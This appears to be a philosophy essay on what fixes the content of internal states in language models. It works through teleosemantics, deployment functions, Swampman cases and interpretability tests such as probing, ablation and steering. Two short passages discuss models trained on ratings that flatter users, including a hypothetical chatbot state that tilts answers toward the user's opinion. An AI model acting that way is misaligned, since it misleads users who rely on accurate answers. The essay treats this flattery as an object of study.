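### Does next-word prediction select for tracking the world?

Developers first train language models on text alone, and critics doubt that such a model's states could be about anything else. Stevan Harnad raised an early form of this worry in 1990 as the "symbol grounding problem". He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training puts direct pressure on a model to produce likely or pleasing continuations, not to represent the world or the truth. The question is whether a model comes to represent the world as a means of producing those continuations.

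If we apply the frog theories to r in the umbrella network, none of them gives "it is raining".

| | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's signal | there is food here | something small, dark and moving is here |
| r = 1 | the next word is "umbrella" | the text mentions dark clouds |
| Times r = 1 is false, out of 500 | 50 | 0 |

On Millikan's theory, the head is the consumer, and r represents that "umbrella" comes next, because that is what made the head's response succeed. On Neander's theory, which she offered only for perception, the content is what r responds to, and r can't respond to a word the network hasn't seen yet. Dretske's theory excludes rain too, because training can't have recruited r for indicating something it never strictly indicated.

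Training depended on the next word rather than on rain, even though the two always go together in these texts, like the two properties in Fodor's pond: "umbrella" follows on all the rainy days and no others. The same texts would have produced the same updates whatever the weather, as on the planet where ash falls, but different next words would have changed the updates even if the weather had been the same. Natural selection depended on food in the same way, since frogs that ate flies that looked right but didn't nourish them would have starved. The weather affected training only through its effect on what people wrote.

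A defender of "rain" can answer that this reason is part of the explanation. In the richer network where r is 1 when at least two of three cues are present, combining the cues helps because rain causes all of them and also the word "umbrella". I find this persuasive as an account of why the training worked, but it isn't clear that it fixes what r is for. A network trained on novels would get the same benefit from combining the same cues, and its r would have the same function, even though it rains only in the stories and no actual rain played any part in r's history.

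Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of a model that tracks more than its text is a network trained on Othello games. It received only lists of moves, yet probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Tracking the board helps predict legal moves, so training plausibly selected for it. But under Neander's rule for means and ends, this is selection for tracking the board as a means of predicting moves. The list of moves also completely determines the board, so the claim that the board is in a given state and the claim that the moves so far produce that state are always true or false together. Texts about rain don't determine the weather, and we need to know which of the two the network's state is about when they don't match.

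### Does human feedback add the world?

Developers often follow training on text with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this gives some language models the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding" and hold that the important one is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They argue that a text-only model can have reference without a body or a camera, and that a model trained on images as well as text may lack it, because learning to match captions to pictures is not enough by itself. They don't claim that any of these models understand what they produce.

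Human feedback could make the umbrella network's training depend on the weather itself. Suppose a rater sits by a window and approves when the network predicts "umbrella" on a rainy day or another word on a dry one. If the weather changed while the texts stayed the same, the ratings would change, and so would the updates. But if the rater sits in a room without windows and judges whether "umbrella" sounds right after "dark clouds", training still depends on the text alone. Both raters could leave the network with exactly the same weights. So the effect of feedback on content would depend on what the raters check, and training with human feedback doesn't guarantee that they check anything outside the text.

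Even with a window, the ratings reflect what the rater believes. Shea gives the example of a child who learns to clap because a parent smiled at earlier attempts, and says the clapping therefore has the function of making the parent smile. By the same reasoning, a model trained on ratings has the function of getting approval. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar reason for scepticism, that such models learn to tell people what they want to hear.

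Even so, r may still have content about the world. For Shea, the function belongs to the system's output, and an internal state gets its content from a correlation that helps explain how the system performs that function. If raters approve only of what they have checked by looking out the window, then r's correlation with rain helps explain the approval. But Shea counts only correlations that play an unmediated part in the explanation, and a critic could say that r's correlation with rain explains approval only through its correlation with the rater's beliefs. When a rater mistakes a garden sprinkler for rain, for example, training rewards output that matches the rater's false belief.

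SmartCredit has the same problem, because it was trained to match human assessors' scores, without any data on whether people repaid their loans. Suppose the assessors underrated everyone from one part of town. A score of 550 for Lucie, who lives there, could be a false report of her credit-worthiness or an accurate prediction of the score an assessor would have given her. If we consider only what training selected for, it seems to be a prediction of the assessor's score.

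Cappelen and Dever draw on another kind of history to explain the content "high risk". They start from the idea behind Kripke's Moses story, that a word's causal history can settle what it refers to. The assessors were talking about credit risk, however badly they judged it, and SmartCredit got its scores from them. On this view, Lucie's score of 550 is about credit risk and may be wrong. This helps with outputs, which take over a role that people's judgements already had. It is harder to apply to hidden directions such as r, which had no use to inherit from before training produced it. Cappelen and Dever use function to answer a different question, what makes an output count as applying a property to someone.

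### A network that arose by accident

If content depends on history, two things can be physically identical even though only one has content. Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with Swampman, a perfect replica of Davidson created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson's friends would notice no difference, but nothing in Swampman's brain has ever been selected for anything, so by standard teleosemantics he has no beliefs about them or about philosophy.

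The story is easier to set up with a network, since a network is a list of numbers. The umbrella network has seven. If we store each in 16 bits, a string of random bits would match all seven about once in 5 × 10³³ tries. Suppose one does match. The accidental network then gives the same answers as the trained one on every text, and every probe and intervention gives the same result on both. Standard teleosemantics nonetheless implies that r has content in the trained network and none in the accidental one.

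Copies of a trained network descend from it, as a chick's heart descends from its parents' hearts, so it's natural to count them as inheriting its functions. A copy and a network that has the same weights by accident may be identical files on the same disk, and an investigator could tell them apart only by finding out where each came from.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no contentful states and argue that our contrary intuition is mistaken. Someone in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, though such water was never possible. Likewise, if thought is historical by nature, we can imagine a Swampman who thinks, but he couldn't exist. Neander adds that we are used to things that look designed being products of design, natural or otherwise, and that this habit misleads us about accidents. People resist this answer partly because it's hard to believe that an exact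 replica of a person would feel nothing. Nobody thinks that the umbrella network feels anything, so its case raises only the question of content.

Shea thinks Millikan's answer is incomplete. Millikan points out that Swampman doesn't belong to the human species, which is a historical kind, so generalisations about humans needn't apply to him. But if Swampman fell off a cliff, he would fall just as a human does, so we need a reason to think that generalisations about content, unlike those about falling, depend on history. Shea's reason is that content explains success and failure, and a system without a history has neither. He imagines two machines that came about by accident. Catcher reaches out and catches passing objects, while Misser reaches just to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. Each behaves reliably, and nothing yet makes one a success and the other a failure.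 If a chance event then made Catcher move like Misser, we could equally say that it had started to fail or that it was succeeding at something new, because it has no history.

The same holds for the two versions of the umbrella network. If the original and the rewired one both arose by chance, we could describe the rewired one as failing to predict "umbrella" on rainy days or as succeeding at predicting it on dry days. Some philosophers define a trait's function by what it would contribute, without reference to its history, and on this definition Swampman has contents immediately. Shea objects that too many things could be beneficial in some circumstances. Neural networks support his objection, since for any network we can write down a loss on which it would score perfectly.

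Shea limits what he has to accept about systems that arise by accident. A Swampman's conscious thoughts may have contents from the start, on grounds that his theory doesn't cover, and simpler states gain contents as soon as the system learns from feedback or acts in ways that keep it alive. An accidental Catcher that interacted with a few objects and adjusted its reach would soon have the function of catching. But a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from the texts it reads, and it isn't an organism that its own behaviour could keep alive, so r wouldn't acquire a content in either of these ways, however long the network ran. People might make more copies of the network because it predicts well, which might count as selection, or they might simply use it, but then its functions would depend on them.

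### How recent must the history be?

Selection continues after a trait first evolves. Penguins' ancestors had wings for flying, but penguins' flippers aren't for flying, and neither are an emu's wing stumps. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded that a trait's function depends on the selection that has recently maintained it, not the selection that first produced it. Peter Schwartz added that a trait can keep its function through a period without variation for selection to act on, as long as it remains useful.

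This matters for any model that is trained further. Suppose a developer trains the umbrella network to predict the next word and later continues training it with a different loss.

| What the new training does | If original selection counts | If only recent selection counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on rewarding correct next words | r keeps its function | r keeps its function |
| Uses texts that never involve r | r keeps its function | r loses it in time, or keeps it while it is still useful (Schwartz) |
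| Rewards r for doing something else | r keeps its old function and may often be false | r takes on a new function and may often be true |

The choice of theory matters most in the bottom row, where the same value of r, from the same weights, is an error on one view and correct on the other. Something similar happens in chatbots when training on ratings follows training on text. If original selection counts, the directions that text training produced keep the functions it gave them, and training on ratings can give functions only to what it newly creates. If recent selection counts, training on ratings can also change the functions of older directions, but only where it acts on them.

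Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest finding the relevant stretch of a trait's history by tracing the trait back through its ancestors and cutting the line wherever selection for a given effect started or stopped. Only the stretch containing the present trait counts. Biologists can rarely find the exact place to cut, but a developer has a log of every training step and can tell when one loss replaced another. Even so, the change of loss may not be the right place to cut. If the new loss includes the old one as a component, selection for the old effect hasn't stopped, and r could have both functions at once. A single step on the new loss also leaves the weights nearly unchanged, and it seems strange to say that this step alone ends what thousands of earlier steps established.

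Shea calls his view a "very modern history" theory, because what an individual has learned recently is enough to create a function. But his definition doesn't make older functions lapse, and he allows that an animal's functions can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends current straight to the reward centres of its brain. It then has a learned function that does nothing for its survival and works against its evolved ones. A network trained to raise a readout of its own activations would be in a similar position. On Shea's account, its older functions could still make the high readings count as errors, even while the new training was rewarding them.

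## Can the purpose people use a network for settle what its states mean?

Suppose someone found the umbrella network that arose by accident and used it to work out from old diaries whether it had rained. The network has no training history, so on standard teleosemantics its r represents nothing. Its user would still say that it got the weather wrong on dry days with dark clouds. When people give a thing a job, the job sets a standard for doing it well. A stone used to hold a door open is a doorstop, although nobody made it for that, and it's a poor doorstop if it slides. If the same is true of the parts inside a network, the meaning of r could depend on what people use the network for now, regardless of how it was trained.

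### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, turns this idea into an account of content. AI systems are artifacts, so we can't assume that their parts get functions the way a frog's parts do. A system has a deployment function to do X if people design it, deploy it or use it to do X. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F.

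Hurshman objected in 2024 that people's intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because the engineers have no beliefs about those parts. The abstract responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming plates because that is how they served this purpose. Likewise, r could have a function in a network whose developers had never heard of r.

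The deployment account avoids a problem with the training-history account. The umbrella network's training depended on the next word and never on the weather itself, which made it hard to say that r was about rain. Here, it's enough that people use the network to find out about the weather and that r helps them do so. But people can't make r represent something just by wanting it to. If they used the umbrella network to predict lottery numbers, the network would have that function and fail at it, but r wouldn't represent lottery numbers because it would contribute nothing to predicting them.

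The abstract sets three tests for any account of the functions that fix content in AI systems.

1. There must be a standard of correctness, so that a part that stops making its usual contribution is malfunctioning and not merely doing something else.
2. There must be room for error. If r has the function of carrying information about rain and fails to do so, it misrepresents.
3. The functions must matter to what interpretability researchers are trying to explain.

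Etiological functions, which come from past selection, pass the first two tests. According to the abstract, they fail the third because researchers want to predict failures, fix unwanted behaviour and build models that serve people better. Those purposes require knowing how a part contributes to the model's present job, which may not be the job that training shaped it for.

The two accounts often agree, because developers often train a model for the job they then give it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when training rewards a chatbot for accurate answers, it preserves the internal states that help the chatbot answer accurately because those states carry information that matters to success. If a company then uses the chatbot to answer questions, that purpose would give the states much the same content.

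The third test can also count against deployment functions when training and use differ. Suppose raters preferred answers that agreed with them, and training left a chatbot with a state that tracks the user's opinion and tilts its answers towards it. The state makes the chatbot worse at answering factual questions, so it has no deployment function, and on the deployment-function account it doesn't represent the user's opinion. But a researcher trying to stop the flattery would want to say that it does. The training-history account allows this, since training kept the state for tracking opinions. A defender of deployment functions could reply that the company also deploys the chatbot to please its customers. That reply wouldn't cover states behind failures that serve nobody's purpose, which are a large part of what interpretability researchers hope to explain.

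### Functions without a purpose

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed that a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do, if the part can do F and the explanation appeals to this ability. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping explains how the circulatory system moves oxygen around the body. This definition doesn't depend on the part's history or on anyone's wishes.

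A Cummins function can be defined relative to any capacity, including one that nobody wants. If we explain how the umbrella network predicts "umbrella" on 50 dry days, r's function in that explanation is to produce false alarms. The conference abstract therefore argues that Cummins functions are too weak for a theory of content, since a part that behaves differently is merely playing a different role. Deployment functions keep the structure of Cummins's definition but restrict the capacity to something the system is supposed to do.

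Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations*, argues that Cummins functions leave room for malfunction, because a function can be assigned to a type of part and an individual instance can fail to perform it. Certain neurons running from the inner ear fire in proportion to how fast the head is turning, which helps explain how people keep their gaze steady while they move. The explanation assigns this function to neurons of that type, so if one person's neurons don't fire this way, they are malfunctioning. Justin Garson objected that this makes any failure to do what we want a dysfunction, and that his hands aren't defective for lacking retractable metal claws. Hacohen answers that the function comes from a successful explanation of something people can do, and no such explanation mentions claws.

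The deployment account may need the same distinction. In the rewired umbrella network, r is 1 when the text does not mention dark clouds, and the head is unchanged. People still use the network to predict "umbrella", and it still fails at this. But r no longer contributes to correct predictions by tracking rain, so under a literal reading of the definition, it no longer has the function of tracking rain. To say that r has this function and fails at it, we have to treat it as the same type of part as the r in the earlier network, which means considering at least some of the network's recent history. The purpose also doesn't determine whether r or the head is at fault, since repairing either would fix the predictions.

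Hacohen also points out that naming the reflex doesn't tell us which link in its causal chain the neurons represent. When the head turns, fluid in the inner ear lags behind and pushes against a flap, the flap bends hair cells, and the hair cells drive the neurons. The neurons' firing therefore correlates with the speed of the fluid and the state of the flap as well as with head velocity, and the reflex depends on all of these links. According to Hacohen, the neurons represent head velocity because the explanation of the reflex picks out that link.

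The deployment account has the same gap. If people use the umbrella network to find out whether it rained, r helps by tracking rain, but we can equally say that it helps by tracking mentions of dark clouds. The sea wall example favours the second description. The minerals' function was to form plates, which they do directly, and their effect on the wall was the purpose this served. By analogy, r's function would be to respond to mentions of dark clouds, and r would be correct on the 50 dry days even though the network's report was wrong. Anyone who holds that r means rain has to add a rule for choosing between such descriptions.

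### One set of weights, several jobs

Suppose for now that some rule does match r's content to the job. Three groups download identical copies of the umbrella network and run them on the same 1,000 texts.

| What people use the network for | What r = 1 means | Times r = 1 is false, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether it rained | it rained that day | 50 |
| Suggesting the next word to a writer | the next word is "umbrella" | 50 |
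| Finding texts that mention dark clouds | the text mentions dark clouds | 0 |

On a dry day with dark clouds, r = 1 is false in the first copy and true in the third, though no one could distinguish the two networks by measuring them. If a copy passed to someone who used it for a different purpose, its states would change meaning while its weights stayed the same. Anyone who thinks that meaning is a fact about the network itself will find this hard to accept.

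Hacohen defends a similar result for brains. The same neurons in the visual cortex help animals tell both the orientation of an edge and the level of contrast. He holds that the neurons represent orientation relative to an explanation of the first ability and contrast relative to an explanation of the second, and that a theory of content should allow this. So for networks, a developer who has checked that r means rain in a weather product can't assume that the label holds when the same model is used in a search engine, because different outputs count as errors there.

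A network that nobody deploys is a harder case. The definition still covers a research model with no users, as long as somebody designed it to do something. The network trained on legal Othello moves, for example, has the function of predicting legal moves, and the states that track the board contribute to that. But its developers designed it largely by choosing a loss and the training data, so the deployment account relies here on much the same facts as the training-history account. The accidental umbrella network has no designer. Its r would have no content until somebody started to use the network, and would presumably lose that content when the last user stopped.

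Karen Neander objected that, on Cummins's account, there are no functions where nobody has explanatory aims. That is odd, but less odd for a tool than for an animal. She also thought it made Cummins functions useless for explaining minds, because a theory that grounds content in researchers' aims can't then use content to explain those aims. Hacohen accepts that consequence, since he wants to describe the representations that neuroscientists talk about, not to explain thought. The circularity doesn't threaten an account of AI systems either, as long as the people using them have purposes of their own. It could return where the user of one network is another network.

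### Content as part of the explanation

For Egan, by contrast, people's interests affect how we describe a mechanism's states, not what the mechanism is. One example is a filter in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, which takes in light intensities across the retinal image and computes a particular mathematical function of how they vary. That description holds wherever the filter is. In an ear, it would compute the same function and might help with hearing. To explain how the filter helps us see, the theorist adds that its outputs represent sharp changes in light. Egan calls this an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain but isn't part of the theory itself.

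She illustrates the gloss with a fictional mechanism, Visua, which responds to the edges of objects and so helps its owner to see. A duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently responds to shadows, which is just as helpful there. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property covering both edges and shadows. This is accurate, but the book sells badly on Earth because readers want to know how they see edges. A joint textbook for the umbrella network and its twin on the planet of falling ash could similarly say that r represents "something falling that people keep off with umbrellas".

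On Egan's account, error exists only relative to a task. If the task is to see objects, the filter makes a mistake when it marks a shadow as an edge, even though it is computing the same function as always. A state's content also isn't essential to it, so the same state could have a different content, or none, in another setting.

Her distinction implies that retraining can change a state's mathematical description without changing its gloss. The single training update described earlier clearly changed the mathematical description of r, since r now responds slightly to people hurrying. But the gloss "it is raining" explains as much as it did before, because the network is right on the same 900 texts and for nearly the same reason, so we would still say that r means rain. If further training made the gloss useless, we would drop it. On this view, saying that r kept its meaning just means that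 the old gloss is still useful, and there is no deeper fact that we could be wrong about.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For*, asks what scientists gain by using the notion of representation, and sets aside the question of what representation is. Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach will watch what goes in and what comes out, guess that it adds numbers, and label its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s. They can then use arithmetic as a model of the wiring. Neuroscientists use the environment as a model in the same way. When they describe part of the brain as representing faces, they use the relation between an object's features and its being a face as a model of what that part of the brain does.

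Richmond treats misrepresentations as cases the model doesn't fit. Researchers can ignore them, as mineralogists ignore imperfect crystals, or study them if they reveal something about the mechanism, as when people see faces in electrical outlets. For the umbrella network, the rule about dark clouds is a more accurate model of the wiring than the rule about rain, but only the rule about rain helps explain how the network gets the weather right. Retraining may make the weather a worse model of what the network does.

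This doesn't let researchers choose whatever content they like. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both the mouse's location and the turn it is about to make. But it correlates with the turn only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so Richmond argues that ordinary scientific standards favour saying that the activity represents location.

### Three ways to use the word

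Baker and colleagues sort existing notions of representation into three levels rather than looking for one correct notion. The first is the broad usage described earlier, which requires only that a state carry information. The second also requires the information to be usable, meaning relevant to a task, in a format that a later stage could read, or both. The third requires the system to actually use the state. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, and a state can satisfy a later one without satisfying an earlier one.

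At the first level, a state can't misrepresent anything, as the prism glasses example showed. At the second, a state is wrong relative to the task the researcher has assumed. Suppose a brain area responds to electrical outlets as it does to faces. It carries information about faces-or-outlets, and its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume its job is to find people. At the third level, a state misrepresents when it makes the system act as if something were there that isn't.

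Retraining can pull the levels apart. Here are three ways in which further training might leave the umbrella network.

| After further training | r carries information about rain | A linear readout can recover it well from r | The network uses r as a sign of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head ignores r, which is otherwise unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| The head ignores r, which is now 1 without dark clouds and either 0 or 2 with them, depending on an irrelevant detail | yes | no | no |
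| r is 1 on every text, and the head is unchanged | no | no | yes |

In the second row, r still carries 0.53 bits about rain, but if the detail appears in half of the texts, no single threshold on r classifies more than 70% of them correctly. In the last row, r carries no information about the weather, yet it makes the network respond to all 500 dry days as if it were raining. Whether r still represents rain has a definite answer in every cell, but the answers differ within a row.

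Baker and colleagues don't see this as a defect. They point out that a network trained on a new task may repurpose its old representations, much as a brain area that may have evolved for faces and objects now helps people to read. A repurposed state isn't necessarily in error, and there may be several legitimate answers to what it is for. The answers can also depend on who is using the state. To an infant, its distress may represent only its own condition, but in the system that includes a parent, the distress represents a need for help. A monitor attached to the umbrella network in the first row would be an outside user, like the parent, so r could still mean rain to the people watching the monitor after it had stopped meaning anything to the head.

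### The realist's reply

Realists think that whether a state represents, and what it represents, doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. Neander and William Ramsey argue that deflationary views such as Egan's face a dilemma. If being a representation is a trivial status that explainers assign, deflationists are in effect denying that brains represent anything. If the status is substantial, a realist can define it and include whatever the deflationist has noticed about context. Ramsey adds that representations have effects, which a convenient description could not have.

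Richmond replies that his view escapes the dilemma because it doesn't say what representation is. He is a realist about neurons, their activity and the truth of theories about them. An ecologist can correctly explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree". Stubbing your toe on a tree shows that the object exists, but not that something makes it a tree. Similarly, an intervention on r shows that r exists and affects the output, but not that r has its own content. Baker and colleagues also think that the question of which states "really" represent is much less pressing in neuroscience, though they still ask the related question of whether a brain really has the structure that a given theory attributes to it.

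The realist's best argument about retrained directions concerns disagreement. Suppose that after retraining, r is 1 on many more dry days than before. One developer says that r still means rain and is now often false, and another says that it now means something else. On the realist view that Egan describes, a state has its content essentially, so a direction with a different content would be a different representation, and at most one of the developers can be right. On the deflationary and pluralist views, both can be right, each relative to a task. The realist can object that this makes error too easy to remove. A developer whose training had spoiled r could redescribe the task as whatever r now does and report no errors.

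Deployment functions offer some protection here, because a developer can't change what people use a network for by redescribing it. If readers of old diaries still rely on the network to find out whether it rained, its reports of rain on dry days are errors, whatever label the developer puts on r. To show that r is wrong too, the realist needs a further argument that identifies one content for r from among those that fit its causes and effects.

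## How can one test what a direction represents?

Researchers have to label directions even though philosophers haven't agreed on what fixes their content. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes tests that don't depend on choosing one theory. It takes three conditions for representation that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment on a network.

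Harding divides the network at one layer, so that the earlier layers produce the activations and the later layers turn them into an output. She also fixes a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property, such as whether it is raining, if they meet three criteria.

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
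3. Misrepresentation: the activations for an input could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory and not as a definition, because philosophers fill in the details differently.

### Turning the criteria into experiments

To test for information, a researcher fits a readout on some texts and measures its loss on others. The loss is the readout's average surprise at the true label, in bits. It can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so

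I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

where Z is the property and h the activations. In the umbrella network, a readout that gives rain a probability of 0.9 when r = 1 and 0.1 when r = 0 has a loss of 0.47 bits, which gives the same 0.53 bits as before. The activations pass if the loss is below a threshold that the researcher chooses.

It is harder to test whether the network uses the information. The researcher wants to remove it and see whether the output gets worse, but nobody knows how the later layers extract it. Harding therefore uses readouts as substitutes for the later layers. These must predict the property successfully, and they should be ones that the later layers could plausibly resemble, such as linear readouts that no smaller readout can match. The experiment has four steps.

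1. Fit several such readouts for the property, and others for properties that should stay the same.
2. Alter the activations so that every readout for the property becomes less certain.
3. Check that the readouts for the other properties give nearly the same answers as before.
4. Run the later layers on the altered activations and see whether the output gets worse "in an expected way".

An alteration that passes steps 2 and 3 is an ablation. Step 4 matters because worse output alone is weak evidence of what a direction represents. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an ablation removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead continues with "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the verb is still singular 99% of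 the time.

Actual experiments only approximate this. One method fits a linear readout, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats until no linear readout succeeds. Harding points out that this removes more information than the test needs and can damage other properties, while a nonlinear readout may still succeed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks that Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. Removing the information should hurt performance more than removing the same amount of information at random, and putting it back should restore most of the performance.

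A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations instead of making them uninformative. Suppose BERT, a language model, has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Its activations may represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher alters them until every readout for part of speech favours "noun", with a penalty for changing the readouts for other properties. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the result supports the explanation. An interchange intervention, which copies activations from another sentence, couldn't show this by itself because it assumes that the network represented that other sentence correctly.

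*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests the same criterion by causing an error. The researcher transfers information from an input that has the property to one that doesn't, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having it. This test is easier to pass than Harding's correction because it shows only that a state can be wrong, while Harding's correction identifies inputs on which it is wrong.

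### Four labels for r

In the umbrella network, we can ablate r by setting it to 0.5 on every text. The head then gives "umbrella" a probability of about 0.5 whatever the text mentions. We would expect this if the network had lost its information about rain, but also if it had lost its information about dark clouds, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two labels.

The correction seems more promising. For each candidate label, we set r to 1 on the texts where the label is true and to 0 on the others, then count how many predictions get better and how many get worse.

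| Label for r = 1 | Accuracy of a readout from r | Texts where correction helps | Texts where it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| The next word is "umbrella" | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| The text mentions dark clouds | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The text mentions people hurrying | 58% | 60 | 360 |

The test rules out the idea that r represents people hurrying, since r carries little information about them and "correcting" it mostly does damage. Correcting r to match whether it is raining helps on the 50 dry days with dark clouds and the 50 rainy days without them, so r seems to misrepresent the weather in 100 texts. The label "the next word is 'umbrella'" gets the same score as rain because the two labels are true of the same texts.

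However, the correction for rain does not satisfy Harding's third step. Because r carries information about both rain and dark clouds, a readout for dark clouds is right on every text before the correction and wrong on 100 afterwards. Harding accepts that when a researcher can't alter one property without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. She also suggests looking at inputs where one property is present without the other. On those 100 texts r always follows the clouds, but the network also predicts the wrong word on all of them, as we would expect if r means rain and misrepresents it. If a correction must leave the cloud readout unchanged, none is possible, but if we relax that requirement, r misrepresents rain. The result therefore depends on which properties the researcher decides to hold fixed.

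### Does a representation have to help?

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature.

1. Information: the state carries information about the feature.
2. Exploitability: the system is able to use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
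4. Role: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Without the fourth condition, representations would be everywhere. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the printer's factory, but only the information about the streets affects how people use the map.

Yetman tests the first two conditions with readouts and the others with interventions. One example is the network trained on Othello games. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues altered its activations so that a readout classified one of the opponent's stones as the player's own, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This change in the moves is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because it matches the content that the readout assigned to the state.

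The four conditions include neither misrepresentation nor a task. Yetman objects that Harding's criteria only show that a state represents something relative to a task, which makes them less general. If a map represents Toronto, that should help explain how its owner makes any trip in the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Harding makes the criteria relative to a task partly to avoid the dispute over whether language models represent the world or only text.

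The disagreement about misrepresentation starts from the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail reliably, though they are still using a map. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other road. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor error explains anything on its own, so something needn't be capable of error to count as a representation. Knowledge also supports this, since it is a kind of representation and nobody can know something false.

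These cases show that an error needn't lead to failure. But Harding's third criterion requires only that a state be able to misrepresent, and the cases don't show that a state could represent something without that ability. The driver's map is wrong about most of the city, and even knowledge involves a belief that could have been false. Harding also says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse. Yetman's objection is stronger against her experiments, which measure performance.

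In the rewired umbrella network, r is 1 when the text doesn't mention dark clouds, and the head is unchanged. Setting r to 0.5 to ablate it raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.5 on 900 texts and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 on the other 100. Since removing the information about rain mostly helps, it's hard to say that the network uses it to do its task. Yet r carries 0.53 bits about rain, a readout can extract them, and r controls when the network predicts "umbrella". On Yetman's conditions, then, r represents rain and the head uses it badly. That seems the better description. A developer whose model fails reliably would want to know that the information was there.

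### What the tests take for granted

Both sets of conditions combine accounts that earlier sections treated as rivals. The information condition comes from the correlation account, and the conditions about use, behaviour and role come from the causal-role account. Misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness, which Shea takes from evolution or learning and Harding from the task. Harding intends her tests to work with Millikan's and Neander's theories as well as conceptual role semantics. Williams and colleagues class her methods as information-based and point out that theories based on structural correspondence offer other ways to identify contents.

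None of these experiments measures a network's history, so they can't distinguish the trained umbrella network from the one that arose by chance. A training log might help, but Harding notes that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it is unclear which objective should define the task.

The table above relies on our assumption that the network's job is to predict the next word. If people instead use it to find texts that mention dark clouds, and count "umbrella" as a yes, then setting r to match the weather turns 100 correct answers into wrong ones. Whether the same change to r counts as a correction therefore depends on the task the researcher chooses. Yetman's conditions don't require choosing a task, but Yetman leaves open how a state gets one content instead of another.

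### Readouts of information that the network doesn't use

Even an accurate readout shows only that later layers could use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that the readout may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

The best readout for rain in the umbrella network's middle layer gives a weight of 4.39 to the unit for dark clouds and 0.81 to the unit for hurrying people, because hurrying people are weak evidence of rain. It beats a readout of the dark-clouds unit alone by about 0.01 bits. But the network's head gives the hurrying unit no weight, so the readout's direction isn't the one the network uses.

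Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a much wider gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. They studied the finding that people tend to gamble more after a loss that exists only on paper, and less once the loss is final. They computed a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts by taking the model's average layer-18 activation on prompts about settled outcomes and subtracting the average for unsettled ones. This direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new sets, including one that a different model had written.

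They then added the direction to the activations or subtracted it while the model answered 648 prompts that asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. If the model used the direction to choose, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. But the average bet rose by 7.24 francs when they added it at a strength of 50 and by 11.80 francs when they subtracted it at the same strength, and the median change was zero at every strength. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction also barely correlated with the difference in bets (0.07).

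This is good evidence that the readout did not predict how the model would bet. It is weaker evidence that the model represents settled and unsettled outcomes but doesn't use the distinction. Walsh and Barkett also had the model classify each scenario as settled or unsettled. A push of +100 raised the share it called settled only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near chance. That check used a slightly different direction and repeated the instructions in some prompts. Still, if a push barely affects the model's judgement of the property, it may not be changing what the later layers read. The language models they tested without any pushes also didn't follow the human pattern, so it wasn't clear how a push should change the bets.

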